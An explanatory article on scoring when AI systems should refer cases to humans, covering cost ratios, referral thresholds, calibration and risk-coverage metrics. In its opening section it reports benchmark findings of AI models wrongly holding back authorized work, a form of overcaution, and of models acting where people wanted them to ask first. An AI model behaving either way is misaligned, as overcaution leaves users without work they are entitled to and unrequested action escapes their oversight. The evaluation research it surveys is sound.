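# Scoring AI referrals to humans when missed and unneeded referrals do unequal harm

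## What is being scored when an AI refers a question to a person?

An AI system makes a referral when it hands a case to a person instead of answering or acting on its own. For example, a content filter may send a doubtful video to a human reviewer, and a coding agent may ask its user before deleting a file. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this rejection, dates its study back to 1970, and separates two grounds for it: ambiguity, where more than one answer fits the input, and novelty, where the input is unlike the data that trained the system. Work on language models more often uses the word abstention, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as the refusal to answer a query. Other authors use deferral or escalation. Unlike a referral, abstention may leave the user with nobody to turn to, but the scoring problem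 is much the same.

### Four outcomes

A case either needs a person or does not, and the system either refers it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The system is correct when it refers a case that needs a person or handles one that does not. It makes a mistake when it acts on a case that should have gone to a person (a missed referral) or sends a person a case it could have handled (an unneeded referral).

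Sorting cases this way requires deciding which of them needed a person. The decision that the scorer treats as correct is called the reference label, and researchers produce it in two rather different ways.

One approach scores a referral by whether the AI's own answer was wrong. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had language models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether crowd-workers marked a Wikipedia comment as toxic. Each model then chose whether to implement its prediction or escalate to a human. A prediction counted as right if it matched the recorded decision. Under this approach, a more accurate model needs fewer referrals on the same cases.

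The other approach labels the situation, regardless of how capable the system is. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, gave three computer-science students 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as editing a calendar or deleting a file. The students chose whether the agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse, and the majority choice became the label. If most of the students wanted the agent to ask before deleting a file, deleting it without asking was a mistake, even for an agent that could do it flawlessly.

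Keeping the two mistakes apart matters because models differ in which one they make more often. In Pochampally's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8% of the scenarios where the students would have held back, and held back in 19.4% of those where they would have acted. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2% and 29.0%. In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) tested 30 model configurations on 106 workplace scenarios and found a much stronger tilt toward caution. The models wrongly held authorized work on 28.1% of opportunities and wrongly allowed unsafe work on only 1.0%.

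These results can both be true because the two benchmarks pose different problems. Many SteerBench-Work scenarios include signed evidence that has already cleared the risk, whereas DelegationBench mostly leaves open how much the user has permitted. Serdar and Mertayak also concede that they had no check on whether the scenarios labeled "proceed" were harder than the ones labeled "hold".

### A thousand cases

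Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases, of which 50 need a person. Policy A refers 100 cases, including 30 of the 50. Policy B refers 400, including 48 of the 50. The table compares these policies with two extremes, never referring and always referring. In the table, R is the harm of one missed referral divided by the harm of one unneeded referral.

| Policy | Needed and made | Missed | Unneeded | Rightly not made | Accuracy | Cost | Cheapest when R is |
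|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never refer | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 95% | 50R | below 2.3 |
| A | 30 | 20 | 70 | 880 | 91% | 20R + 70 | 2.3 to 15.7 |
| B | 48 | 2 | 352 | 598 | 64.6% | 2R + 352 | 15.7 to 299 |
| Always refer | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 5% | 950 | above 299 |

Never referring scores highest on accuracy, the share of cases that a policy sorts correctly. A system that cannot refer cases would score 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 cases don't need a person. Policy A scores 91% and Policy B scores 65%.

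The cost column assumes that only mistakes do harm and counts one unneeded referral as one unit of harm. A policy's total harm is then R times its missed referrals plus its unneeded ones. Compared with never referring, Policy A catches 30 more cases but makes 70 unneeded referrals, or 2.3 per extra catch, so it reduces total harm if a missed referral is more than 2.3 times as harmful as an unneeded one. Policy B catches 18 more cases than A but makes 282 more unneeded referrals, or 15.7 per extra catch. Referring everything catches the last two cases, with 299 more unneeded referrals for each.

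The best policy therefore depends on the value chosen for R. At R = 5, the total harm is 250 for never referring, 170 for A and 362 for B, so A is best. At R = 50, the totals for the same system are 2,500, 1,070 and 452, so B is best.

Accuracy is the same calculation with R fixed at 1, since it subtracts one point for either kind of mistake. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, prove the general version of this and note that an accuracy score in criminal sentencing would count wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, ICML and FAccT, with a share above 50%.

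The reversal also occurs among real systems. In Serdar and Mertayak's results, by majority verdict over five trials, one DeepSeek V4 Pro configuration missed one necessary referral and made six unneeded ones, while a Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite configuration missed none and made eight unneeded ones. DeepSeek is more accurate, at 93.4% to 92.5%, but Gemini's errors do less total harm if a missed referral is more than twice as harmful as an unneeded one. The difference rests on a handful of scenarios, so it is weak evidence about the two models, but it shows that small differences in error counts can reverse a ranking.

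Other common scores also leave out R. Recall is the share of needed referrals that the system makes, so a system that always refers scores 100%. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, also measures precision, the share of referrals that were needed, but concentrates on recall because precision was generally high. That is reasonable while precision stays high, but recall would be a poor guide to Policy B, where 88% of referrals are unneeded.

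Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) combine the two measures in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed or obscured essential information in programming and database tasks, gave agents a tool for asking a human, and scored the questions with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They worried about an agent that asks fifty questions per task and ends up slower than manual work, and the harmonic mean does penalize that. For the 1,000 cases, Ask-F1 is 0.40 for Policy A, 0.21 for Policy B and 0.10 for always referring. Policy A still scores higher than B even if a missed referral does a hundred times the harm of an unneeded one, although the total harm would then be 2,070 under A and 552 under B.

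### Probabilities behind the counts

A system isn't told in advance which 50 cases need a person, but it can estimate the probability that each case does and refer those with estimates above a threshold. The next section derives that threshold from R.

The method depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system gives 200 cases a 10% probability of needing a person, about 20 of them should turn out to need one. An overconfident system underestimates this probability and keeps cases it should have handed over.

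DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated, then compared these estimates with how often the models were right. The estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averaging across conditions can make a poorly calibrated model look well calibrated. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

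### A cost ratio worked out in money

Few studies try to establish how much harm missed and unneeded referrals each do. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does so for content moderation at the advertising-technology company Zefr. A language model classifies a text or video, and a second, much simpler model estimates how likely the classification is to be correct. The second model bases its estimate on signs of uncertainty, such as the probabilities behind the answer and the first model's reported confidence. If the estimate is below a set level, the item goes to a human reviewer.

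Bachar and colleagues calculated the cost of a review by multiplying review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same company, used that method and got $974 for 1,500 videos, or about 65 cents each. For the cost of an undetected error, Bachar and colleagues estimated the business the company would lose as dissatisfied customers left. They set the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected error.

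The 1.56 figure differs from R because the study counts the cost of every review, including the needed ones, while the 1,000-case example counts only the cost of mistakes. A missed referral costs the company 1.56 times as much as a review but saves it the cost of the needed review, so it loses 0.56 of the cost of a review compared with referring the case. An unneeded referral loses it the cost of a whole review. R is therefore about 0.56, and at these prices a missed referral does less harm than an unneeded one. The company would do best never to refer any of the 1,000 cases above.

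The dollar savings in the study look too large. Its cost formula adds a charge for each missed error and subtracts a credit for each error a reviewer catches, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. With GPT-4o-mini on the text dataset, the reported cost falls from $127 when the company trusts every answer to $38 with selective review. The published figures imply that reviewers saw 148 items and caught about 100 of the 150 errors. At the study's own prices, 148 reviews and 50 remaining errors cost about $122, a saving of about $5. The method still does better than the simpler confidence measures tested against it, the best of which costs about $219 when calculated the same way.

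Bachar and colleagues also state that varying the ratio does not change the rankings. Their sensitivity table lists costs only for their own method, so it cannot show this. Some of its entries also seem inconsistent with the formula. If the decisions are held fixed, the cost can only rise as reviews become more expensive, but for GPT-4o-mini on text it goes from 78 to 38 and then to 178 as the cost of a review steadily increases.

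The main simplification behind the 0.64, according to the study, is that it uses one fixed cost for every review and another for every error. Real costs vary with severity, the reviewer's expertise and the platform's tolerance for risk. The text dataset covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but every undetected error is assigned the same cost, about 85 cents.

The figure also measures harm to the company. Levi and colleagues describe the business as brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from material that advertisers do not want beside them. Harm to a viewer, or to a creator whose video the system wrongly flags, counts only if a customer leaves as a result. The other side of the ratio uses an hourly wage, which does not include the psychological toll on reviewers that the paper mentions. The 0.64 figure may still suit the company's own budgeting, but it would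 be a poor choice for a platform that is accountable to its users.

### Questions of value

A second, more careful look can usually settle whether a video shows alcohol. The parties may still disagree about how harmful a missed referral is relative to an unneeded one, as the brand-safety case shows, but they can agree on which answers were wrong.

Value questions often have no settled correct answer. In a side test, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked models which group of people an autonomous vehicle should save in an unavoidable crash, and treated survey respondents' choices as the correct answers. Those choices are good evidence of what the respondents preferred, but much weaker evidence that a model that chose otherwise made an error, or that the case should have been referred to a person.

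Wen and colleagues treat human values as a reason to abstain that is separate from whether a question has an answer and whether the model is confident in that answer. Even when a model is quite confident in its view on a moral question, there may be reason for it not to make the decision.

People can then dispute both R and the reference label. Pochampally's three students had similar training and were labeling fairly mundane office tasks, yet they agreed unanimously on only 79 of 156 scenarios. In the 1,000-case example, we assumed that 50 cases needed a person. If one group of raters finds 50 such cases and another finds 120, every count in the table changes, whatever the value of R.

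## At what probability should the AI refer?

Take a single case that has a probability p of needing a person. If the AI acts on it, there is a probability p that it has missed a referral. If the AI refers it, there is a probability 1 − p that the referral was unneeded. Counting the harm of an unneeded referral as 1 and the harm of a missed one as R, acting has an expected harm of p × R, and referring has an expected harm of 1 − p. Referring is the less harmful choice when p × R is larger than 1 − p, which rearranges to

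p > 1/(1 + R).

The right-hand side is the referral threshold. If a missed referral does 4 units of harm and an unneeded one does 1, the threshold is 20%. At that probability, acting and referring both have an expected harm of 0.8. At 30%, acting has an expected harm of 1.2 and referring 0.7, so the AI should refer.

The same formula gives the break-even values of R in the 1,000-case example. Policy A refers 100 cases, of which 30% need a person, and 30% is the threshold when R is 2.3. Policy B refers another 300, of which 6% need a person, and 6% is the threshold when R is 15.7.

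### When every referral costs a fee

The calculation so far treats needed referrals as free, but a company that pays reviewers by the hour pays for those too. Suppose each referral costs a fee c and each mistake by the AI does harm valued at H. Acting then does p × H of harm on average, and referring always costs c, so the AI should refer when p is above c/H. If the harm from a mistake is four times the fee, the threshold is 25%.

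The 20% and 25% thresholds differ only in whether the saved fee is subtracted from the harm of a missed referral. As in the content-moderation study at Zefr, a missed referral saves the fee c, so a mistake that costs H does a net harm of H − c, and R is H/c − 1. If the mistake costs four times the fee, R is 3.

At Zefr, where an undetected error cost 1.56 times as much as a review, the threshold is a 64% chance of error. But on a yes-or-no question, an AI with a 64% chance of being wrong could give the opposite answer and be wrong only 36% of the time. With two possible answers and accurate probabilities, a referral can reduce costs only if an error costs more than twice as much as a review. Jiang (2026) proved a similar result in *Answer or Abstain* for systems that learn yes-or-no answers from a limited number of error-free examples. When an error costs less than twice as much as an abstention,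 the option to abstain doesn't reduce the worst-case expected cost. It reduces that cost by at most a factor of 2 when an error costs four times as much as an abstention, and by at most a factor of 5 when it costs ten times as much. The argument for switching answers doesn't apply when the question is whether an agent needed permission to delete a file, because there is no opposite answer to switch to.

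### Converting between conventions

Tests of language models usually express these harms as points. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining to answer earns 0. Answering earns (1 − p) − p × L on average, where p is now the probability of a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores higher than declining when the model's confidence, 1 − p, is above t = L/(1 + L). L is the same quantity as R, because declining a question the model would have got right gives up 1 point and answering one it gets wrong loses L.

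| R, or error penalty L | Harm of an error divided by the referral fee | Refer when the probability of needing a person is above | Required confidence t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.56 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 19 | 20 | 5% | 95% |
| 99 | 100 | 1% | 99% |

Some authors use "cost ratio" for the second column. If R is defined that way, the required confidence is 1 − 1/R, so a ratio of 4 requires 75% confidence rather than 80%. The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposed stating the required confidence in a test's instructions, gives a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence. The correct penalty is 3, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses 3 when it reproduces the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which scores assistants that search a set of documents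 before answering, sets a penalty of 4, which requires 80% confidence.

Different sets of points can require the same confidence. For a 75% threshold, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 0.25 for a correct answer, subtracts 0.75 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for declining. Dividing the familiar 1, −3 and 0 by 4 produces the first scheme, and adding 0.75 to each result produces the second. Whether such points change a language model's behavior is an empirical question.

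### Where the rule comes from

The fee form is the older of the two. C. K. Chow derived it in a 1957 paper on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as checks. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints that paper and Chow's 1970 sequel. If a worn character might be a 4 or a 9, the machine could either name it or reject it. Chow assigned a penalty to every pairing of a true character with a decision, because reading a 4 as an asterisk might do less harm than reading it as a 9. The best machine calculates the expected penalty for each decision, including rejection, and chooses the decision with the lowest expected penalty.

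In the 1970 paper, Chow gave every error the same cost, and did likewise for rejections and for correct readings. The machine should then reject a character when its best guess has an error probability above

(cost of rejection − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading).

If correct readings cost nothing, this is the fee divided by the harm.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version for decisions with two options and four outcomes. For referrals, R is the extra harm from missing a needed referral rather than making it, divided by the extra harm from making an unneeded referral rather than handling the case. The harms of the four outcomes affect the decision only through this ratio, so multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the decisions unchanged.

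Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known set of German loan data assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so the two refusals should have the same cost. Correcting this leaves R at 5 but changes the totals. A bank with one customer in each of the four outcomes ends up 8 units worse off than a bank that lends to four reliable customers, compared with 6 under the original costs.

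Other accounting mistakes also move the threshold. Because the Zefr formula double-counts the benefit of catching an error, an AI that minimized it would refer at 32%, half the threshold implied by the company's own prices.

### Targets imply a cost ratio

Many organizations would rather set a target than put a price on a mistake. A hospital might allow an AI at most 1% errors on the cases it handles, or a moderation team might only have the staff to review 200 items a day. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared three such problems:

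- minimizing total cost when each referral has a fixed price;
- handling as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk, the average loss on handled cases, under a cap;
- minimizing selective risk while handling at least a set share of cases.

They proved that the same form of rule solves all of them when the probabilities are known. The AI handles cases with an expected loss below a threshold and refers those above it. If many cases fall exactly at the threshold, it may have to choose at random which of them to refer.

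If each referral carries a fixed penalty, the referral threshold equals that penalty. Franc and colleagues showed that when the average risk is capped instead, the threshold is at or above the cap. It can be higher because safe cases lower the average, which leaves room for cases riskier than the cap.

A target of "at most 1% errors" therefore implies a ratio of harms, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Suppose an AI receives 1,000 cases, with a 0.5% chance of error on 800 of them, 4% on 100 and 20% on the remaining 100. If it handles the 900 safer cases, it can expect 8 errors, a rate of 0.89%, so it can also handle five of the 20% cases without exceeding the target. It refers the other 95. This policy minimizes expected harm only if acting and referring do equal expected harm at a 20% chance of error. R is therefore 4, although a 1% target might suggest 99.

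Suppose the work gets harder, with 600 cases at a 0.5% chance of error, 300 at 4% and 100 at 20%. To meet the same 1% target, the AI can handle the 600 and only 100 of those at 4%, with 7 expected errors in 700 cases. The target now implies that acting and referring do equal expected harm at 4%, so R is 24. A mistake does no more harm than before, but the target implies that a missed referral is six times as serious as before, relative to an unneeded one. An organization that believes these harms are stable should hold the threshold fixed and let the error rate change. A cap makes more sense when a law or contract specifies the error rate.

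Chow showed in 1970 that the threshold equals the share of additional referrals that remove an error. With the threshold at 4%, referring another 100 cases removes about 4 errors. The threshold is also an upper limit on the error rate. Chow pointed out that if the probabilities are right, a company can calculate the error rate by counting how many cases the machine refers at each threshold, without checking the answers.

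### Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculations above assume that the person always gets the case right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption. The paper concerns a small language model that can hand a task to a stronger and more expensive one, but the algebra also works for a human reviewer. Let b be the probability that the AI's own answer is right and q the probability that the reviewer's is. Acting costs (1 − b) × H on average. Referring costs the fee plus (1 − q) × H. The AI should refer when

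b < q − c/H,

which is the reviewer's reliability minus the fee divided by the harm. In Shaikh's worked example, the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the fee is 15% of the harm, so the AI should refer when its own chance of being right is below 75%. With a perfect reviewer, the figure would be 85%.

Shaikh uses one value of q for every case and acknowledges that a realistic value would vary with difficulty. This matters because people probably struggle with many of the same cases as the AI. If the reviewer is right only 60% of the time on a difficult kind of case, the threshold for those cases falls to 45%. An AI with a 50% chance of being right should then keep the case, whereas it should refer the case to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. Reviewers may also become less reliable as they tire, so the right threshold for one case may depend on how many others the AI has referred.

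An AI may also be able to gather more evidence before it decides. Shaikh simulated a 40-step task in which each step takes very little compute and provides more evidence about whether the final answer will be right. The best policy used the 75% threshold only at the last step. Before that, it handed over only when the chance of success was below a threshold that rose from 2% to 8%. A policy that ignored the value of waiting handed over 68% of tasks instead of 40%, used more compute and was right less often (93.4% against 96.0%). The simulation's evidence comes from a known distribution, so these results are weak evidence about real models. Waiting also has little downside only if the intermediate steps do no harm, which isn't true of an agent that deletes files as it goes.

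### Costs that differ by case

A bank loses more by approving a fraudulent $1,000 payment than a fraudulent $50 one. In an example from Elkan, refusing a fraudulent card payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. This is the same rule as before, with a separate R for each payment. A single threshold would stop too many small payments or let through too many large fraudulent ones.

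An answer can also be wrong in more than one way. Suppose it has a 5% chance of a minor error that costs $1 and a 1% chance of a serious error that costs $100. The expected loss is $1.05, so a $1 referral is worth making even though the answer is 94% likely to be right. In such cases, the AI needs to estimate the expected loss, not just the probability of error.

### Probabilities that are wrong

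A threshold on biased probabilities works like a different threshold on the true ones. If an overconfident AI reports half the true probability that a case needs a person, a 20% threshold makes it refer only cases where the true probability is at least 40%. That would be the right policy if a missed referral did 1.5 times as much harm as an unneeded one, rather than 4 times as much.

The simplest remedy for distorted probabilities is to adjust the threshold. Elkan recommended this for naive Bayes classifiers, simple statistical models that tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases in the right order. The threshold is set at the reported probability that corresponds to the desired true probability. This only works if the distortion is consistent. GPT-5-mini's implied estimates of its own accuracy were too low in some conditions and too high in others, so no single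 adjustment can correct both.

The AI's probabilities will also be biased if cases that need a person become more or less common after training. Elkan derived an exact correction for this. Suppose half the cases in the training data needed a person, but only 5% do once the AI is in use. The AI will then report 83% for a case whose true probability is 20%. If the threshold stays at 20%, the AI will refer cases with a true probability as low as 1.3%, as if R were 76. The correction assumes that the cases that need a person are otherwise like those in training, and so are the cases that don't. This may be false if the AI has moved to a new kind of work.

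Shaikh proved that if the threshold is right for the costs, inaccurate probabilities raise the cost per case by at most the harm of a wrong answer multiplied by the average error in the probabilities. With a harm of $100 and an average error of 5 percentage points, the limit is $5. The worst losses come from confident mistakes. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the model handed over fewer tasks than before.

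Calibration alone is not enough, either. In the 1,000-case example, 50 cases need a person, so an AI that gave every case a 5% probability would be perfectly calibrated. But it could only refer all of the cases or none.

### Probabilities known only within a range

For an unfamiliar kind of case, the evidence may show only that somewhere between 5% and 45% of such cases need a person. If the whole range is above or below the threshold, the AI can apply the rule as before. If the range includes the threshold, the rule doesn't determine whether to refer.

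Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, studied this problem for decisions with three options, such as an employer's choice to call back a job applicant, turn the applicant down, or defer the decision and ask for more information. They judged each option by its worst-case regret, the most its outcome could fall short of the best choice for someone who knew which side of the threshold the applicant was on. If the range includes the threshold, deferring minimizes worst-case regret as long as its own regret is no larger than that of either mistake.

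Suppose interviewing an unsuitable applicant has a regret of 10, overlooking a suitable one has a regret of 40, and asking for more information has a regret of 5. The employer should ask. If asking had a regret of 15, the employer should call the applicant back, because the regret could then be at most 10. So uncertainty about the probability justifies a referral only if the referral's regret is low enough. If the employer has to decide at once, Horowitz and Lee showed that the best policy is to randomize, which here means calling the applicant back with a probability of 80%.

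In their model, the cost of a mistake depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. When an AI chooses between acting, with harm p × R, and referring, with harm 1 − p, as at the start, the distance from the threshold matters too. The regret from acting is greatest if the true probability is at the top of the range, and the regret from referring is greatest if it is at the bottom. If the AI doesn't randomize, it minimizes its worst-case regret by referring when the midpoint of the range is above the threshold. With R at 4, it should refer a case with a range of 5% to 45%, whose midpoint is 25%, and act on one with a range of 5% to 30%, whose midpoint is 17.5%. An AI that used the midpoint as its estimate would make the same choices, so minimizing worst-case regret is less cautious than it may sound.

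## What do risk-coverage curves show, and what do they leave out?

Developers often have to compare systems before anyone has chosen a referral threshold. For this they use a risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the average loss on the cases the AI handles) against coverage (the share of cases it handles) at every threshold. In this section, a case needed a person if the AI's own answer was wrong.

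### Building a curve by hand

A risk-coverage curve shows how the AI's average loss per handled case changes as it handles more cases, starting with those where it is most confident. The first point covers only its most confident answer, the second covers its two most confident, and so on until it handles every case. If every error counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is the error rate on the handled cases.

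Suppose System X and System Y each answer ten questions, and each system's answers are ranked from most to least confident. X makes one error, at rank 8, which does 50 units of harm. Y makes three errors, at ranks 6, 8 and 10, which do 1 unit of harm each.

| Cases handled | X: errors | X: selective risk | X: risk weighted by harm | Y: errors | Y: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
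| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 6.25 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.111 | 5.56 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.100 | 5.00 | 3 | 0.300 |
| Average over all ten steps | | 0.034 | 1.68 | | 0.108 |

X's curve stays at zero up to 70% coverage, jumps to 12.5%, and then dips because two correct answers follow the error. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average of the ten selective risks. Lower is better, so X does better, with an AURC of 0.034 against 0.108. This average uses evenly spaced coverage levels, as Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) note in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. AURC is therefore the expected selective risk at a coverage chosen uniformly at random. A coverage of 10% counts as much as one of 90%, even if nobody would buy an AI that handled only a tenth of the work.

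If a system's confidence were random, its expected selective risk would equal its overall error rate at every coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this as its baseline. That baseline would be 0.1 for X and 0.3 for Y, so both systems' confidence is somewhat informative.

Published AURC figures are hard to compare because papers calculate them differently and sometimes don't state how. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the coverage range it swept, which gives slightly larger values than other conventions. It also warns that pooling the results of five test runs can give a quite different AURC from averaging the five runs' AURCs. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an earlier result whose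 paper did not state the coverage range. One published figure suggested that the area stopped at 73.7% coverage, but another was hard to reconcile with that, so it calculated everything both ways. Ties can also change the AURC, because the order of equally confident answers is arbitrary. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over the possible orders, which seems the right fix.

### Weighting errors by harm

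Plain AURC assigns the same loss of 1 to X's error and to each of Y's. If we replace that loss with the harm each error does, X's score rises to 1.68 while Y's stays at 0.108, which reverses their order.

Harm weights don't always change which system looks best, but they can change how much work the AI can take on. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) studied AI that answers questions about medical images. It sorted the types of question into three tiers of harm and compared equal weights with weights of 1, 3 and 9. The ranking of methods on each dataset barely changed. With weighted errors capped at 20%, however, the steep weights roughly halved the attainable coverage (the share of questions the AI could answer) on one dataset and slightly raised it on another. A hospital deciding how many questions to hand over would therefore have needed to consider the weights, even though a buyer choosing between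 methods could have ignored them.

Curves can also cross. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) drew cost-weighted curves on five datasets for ordinary training and for training that weights examples by cost. On one dataset, cost-weighted training did worse below about 50% coverage and better above about 70%. The area under each curve does not show which method is better for a company that wants the AI to handle 80% of its cases. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same problem, in which a policy that is better at 50–70% coverage and worse at 80% can still have the better area.

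### The objection to averaging selective risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. AURC averages the error rate across all coverage levels, so an error counts at every level that includes it, divided by the number of cases handled at that level. An error on the most confident answer therefore counts as a whole error, then half an error, then a third, and so on as coverage grows. In a large test set, an error on an answer more confident than 99% of the others gets 6.6 times the weight of an error in the middle of the ranking.

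Their replacement divides by the number of incoming cases instead of the number handled. The result, which they call generalized risk, is the share of all cases in which the AI gives a wrong answer and nobody reviews it. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is the average risk of an undetected failure. For X, generalized risk is 0.1 at the last three steps and zero before them, so AUGRC is 0.03. For Y, it is 0.1 at steps 6 and 7, 0.2 at steps 8 and 9, and 0.3 at step 10, so AUGRC is 0.09. An error's weight now falls linearly with its rank, and the error at the 99th percentile gets twice the weight of the one in the middle.

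Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a score that covers all thresholds:

- it responds both to the model's accuracy and to how well its confidence ranks the answers;
- improving either of these, with the other held fixed, improves the score;
- it measures the quality of the ranking by its distance from the best ranking;
- it works with any kind of confidence score;
- it works with any measure of error.

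They find that AUGRC meets all five and that AURC fails the second and third. A small example shows the second failure. Suppose two systems each make two errors in ten cases, ranked from most to least confident. The first system's errors are at ranks 2 and 10, and the second's are at ranks 5 and 6. Of the 16 possible pairs of an error and a correct answer, the error has the higher confidence in 7 for the first system and 8 for the second, so the first system ranks its answers slightly better with the same accuracy. Lower scores are better on both metrics, but AURC gives the second system the better score (0.149 versus 0.203), while AUGRC gives it to the first (0.10 versus 0.11).

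Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 methods of measuring confidence on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking scored better on AURC because the other method had made a few very confident errors. The other method made 446 errors in all, and four of them produced the first four peaks in its curve. The images behind those four were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. In referrals on value questions, the reference label may itself be in dispute, so a confident "error" may be a case in which the raters were wrong, and AURC gives such cases the most weight.

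Whether AURC's weights are wrong depends on whose risk is being measured. A patient who has just received an AI's answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong, which is selective risk. A hospital adding up a year's harm wants the number of wrong answers that weren't referred to a human, which is generalized risk multiplied by the number of cases. The earlier sections also calculate total harm, so AUGRC fits them better.

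AUGRC adds less than it may seem to when both confidence scores come from the same model. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) makes this point with a formula that Traub and colleagues derived. If a is the model's accuracy and AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random error, then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

With a fixed, AUGRC always ranks two confidence scores in the same order as AUROC does, so it can't serve as an independent check. The formula also shows why X beats Y. Y's confidence is the better guide to its errors, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.78, but X is right 90% of the time and Y 70%. (The formula assumes an unlimited number of cases, so it gives 0.025 and 0.075 here rather than 0.03 and 0.09.)

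AUGRC does nothing about unequal harm unless the evaluator supplies the weights. With them, X scores 1.5 and Y 0.09.

### How many cases a curve needs

An AURC calculated from a test set estimates the AURC for all the cases the AI might receive. If X's one error had fallen at rank 2 instead of rank 8, its AURC would have been 0.193 instead of 0.034, and X would have scored worse than Y.

Zhou and colleagues worked out how quickly this problem shrinks and proved that, in an unlimited population, an error's weight is −ln(s), where s is the share of cases with at least as much confidence. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the top 1%, and it has no upper limit. In a sample of n cases, the most confident answer gets a weight of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n, which is 2.9 for ten cases and 7.5 for a thousand. Small samples therefore tend to underweight the most confident errors,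 and the estimated weights are least reliable for those errors.

The usual formula still converges on the right value as the number of cases, n, grows. Its error shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n), so going from 100 cases to 10,000 reduces the error about sevenfold, whereas the error of an ordinary average would fall tenfold. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the pattern by splitting image and text test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and comparing each batch's AURC with that of the whole set. SELE, an approximation to AURC that Franc and colleagues had proposed for training, stayed well below the true value and did not reliably improve with more cases.

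All of this assumes that errors count equally. Harm weights should make matters worse when rare errors cause most of the harm, because the score then depends on where a handful of cases happen to fall. In the ten-case example, X's entire harm-weighted score comes from one answer.

### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

An ideal ranking would put every correct answer ahead of every error. X's one error would then fall at rank 10, giving an AURC of 0.010, and Y's three errors would fall at ranks 8, 9 and 10, giving an AURC of 0.065. The actual AURCs exceed these ideal values by 0.024 for X and 0.043 for Y.

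Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between real and ideal curves to five sources. Some questions are ambiguous, so even the best possible model sometimes gets them wrong. The model may be too weak for the task. It may rank its answers badly, placing high-confidence errors ahead of low-confidence correct answers. The test set may be too small. The fifth source is practical problems, mainly imperfect training and a change in the kind of cases after training. Ambiguity is the only source that better engineering cannot reduce, but the ideal ranking does not account for it.

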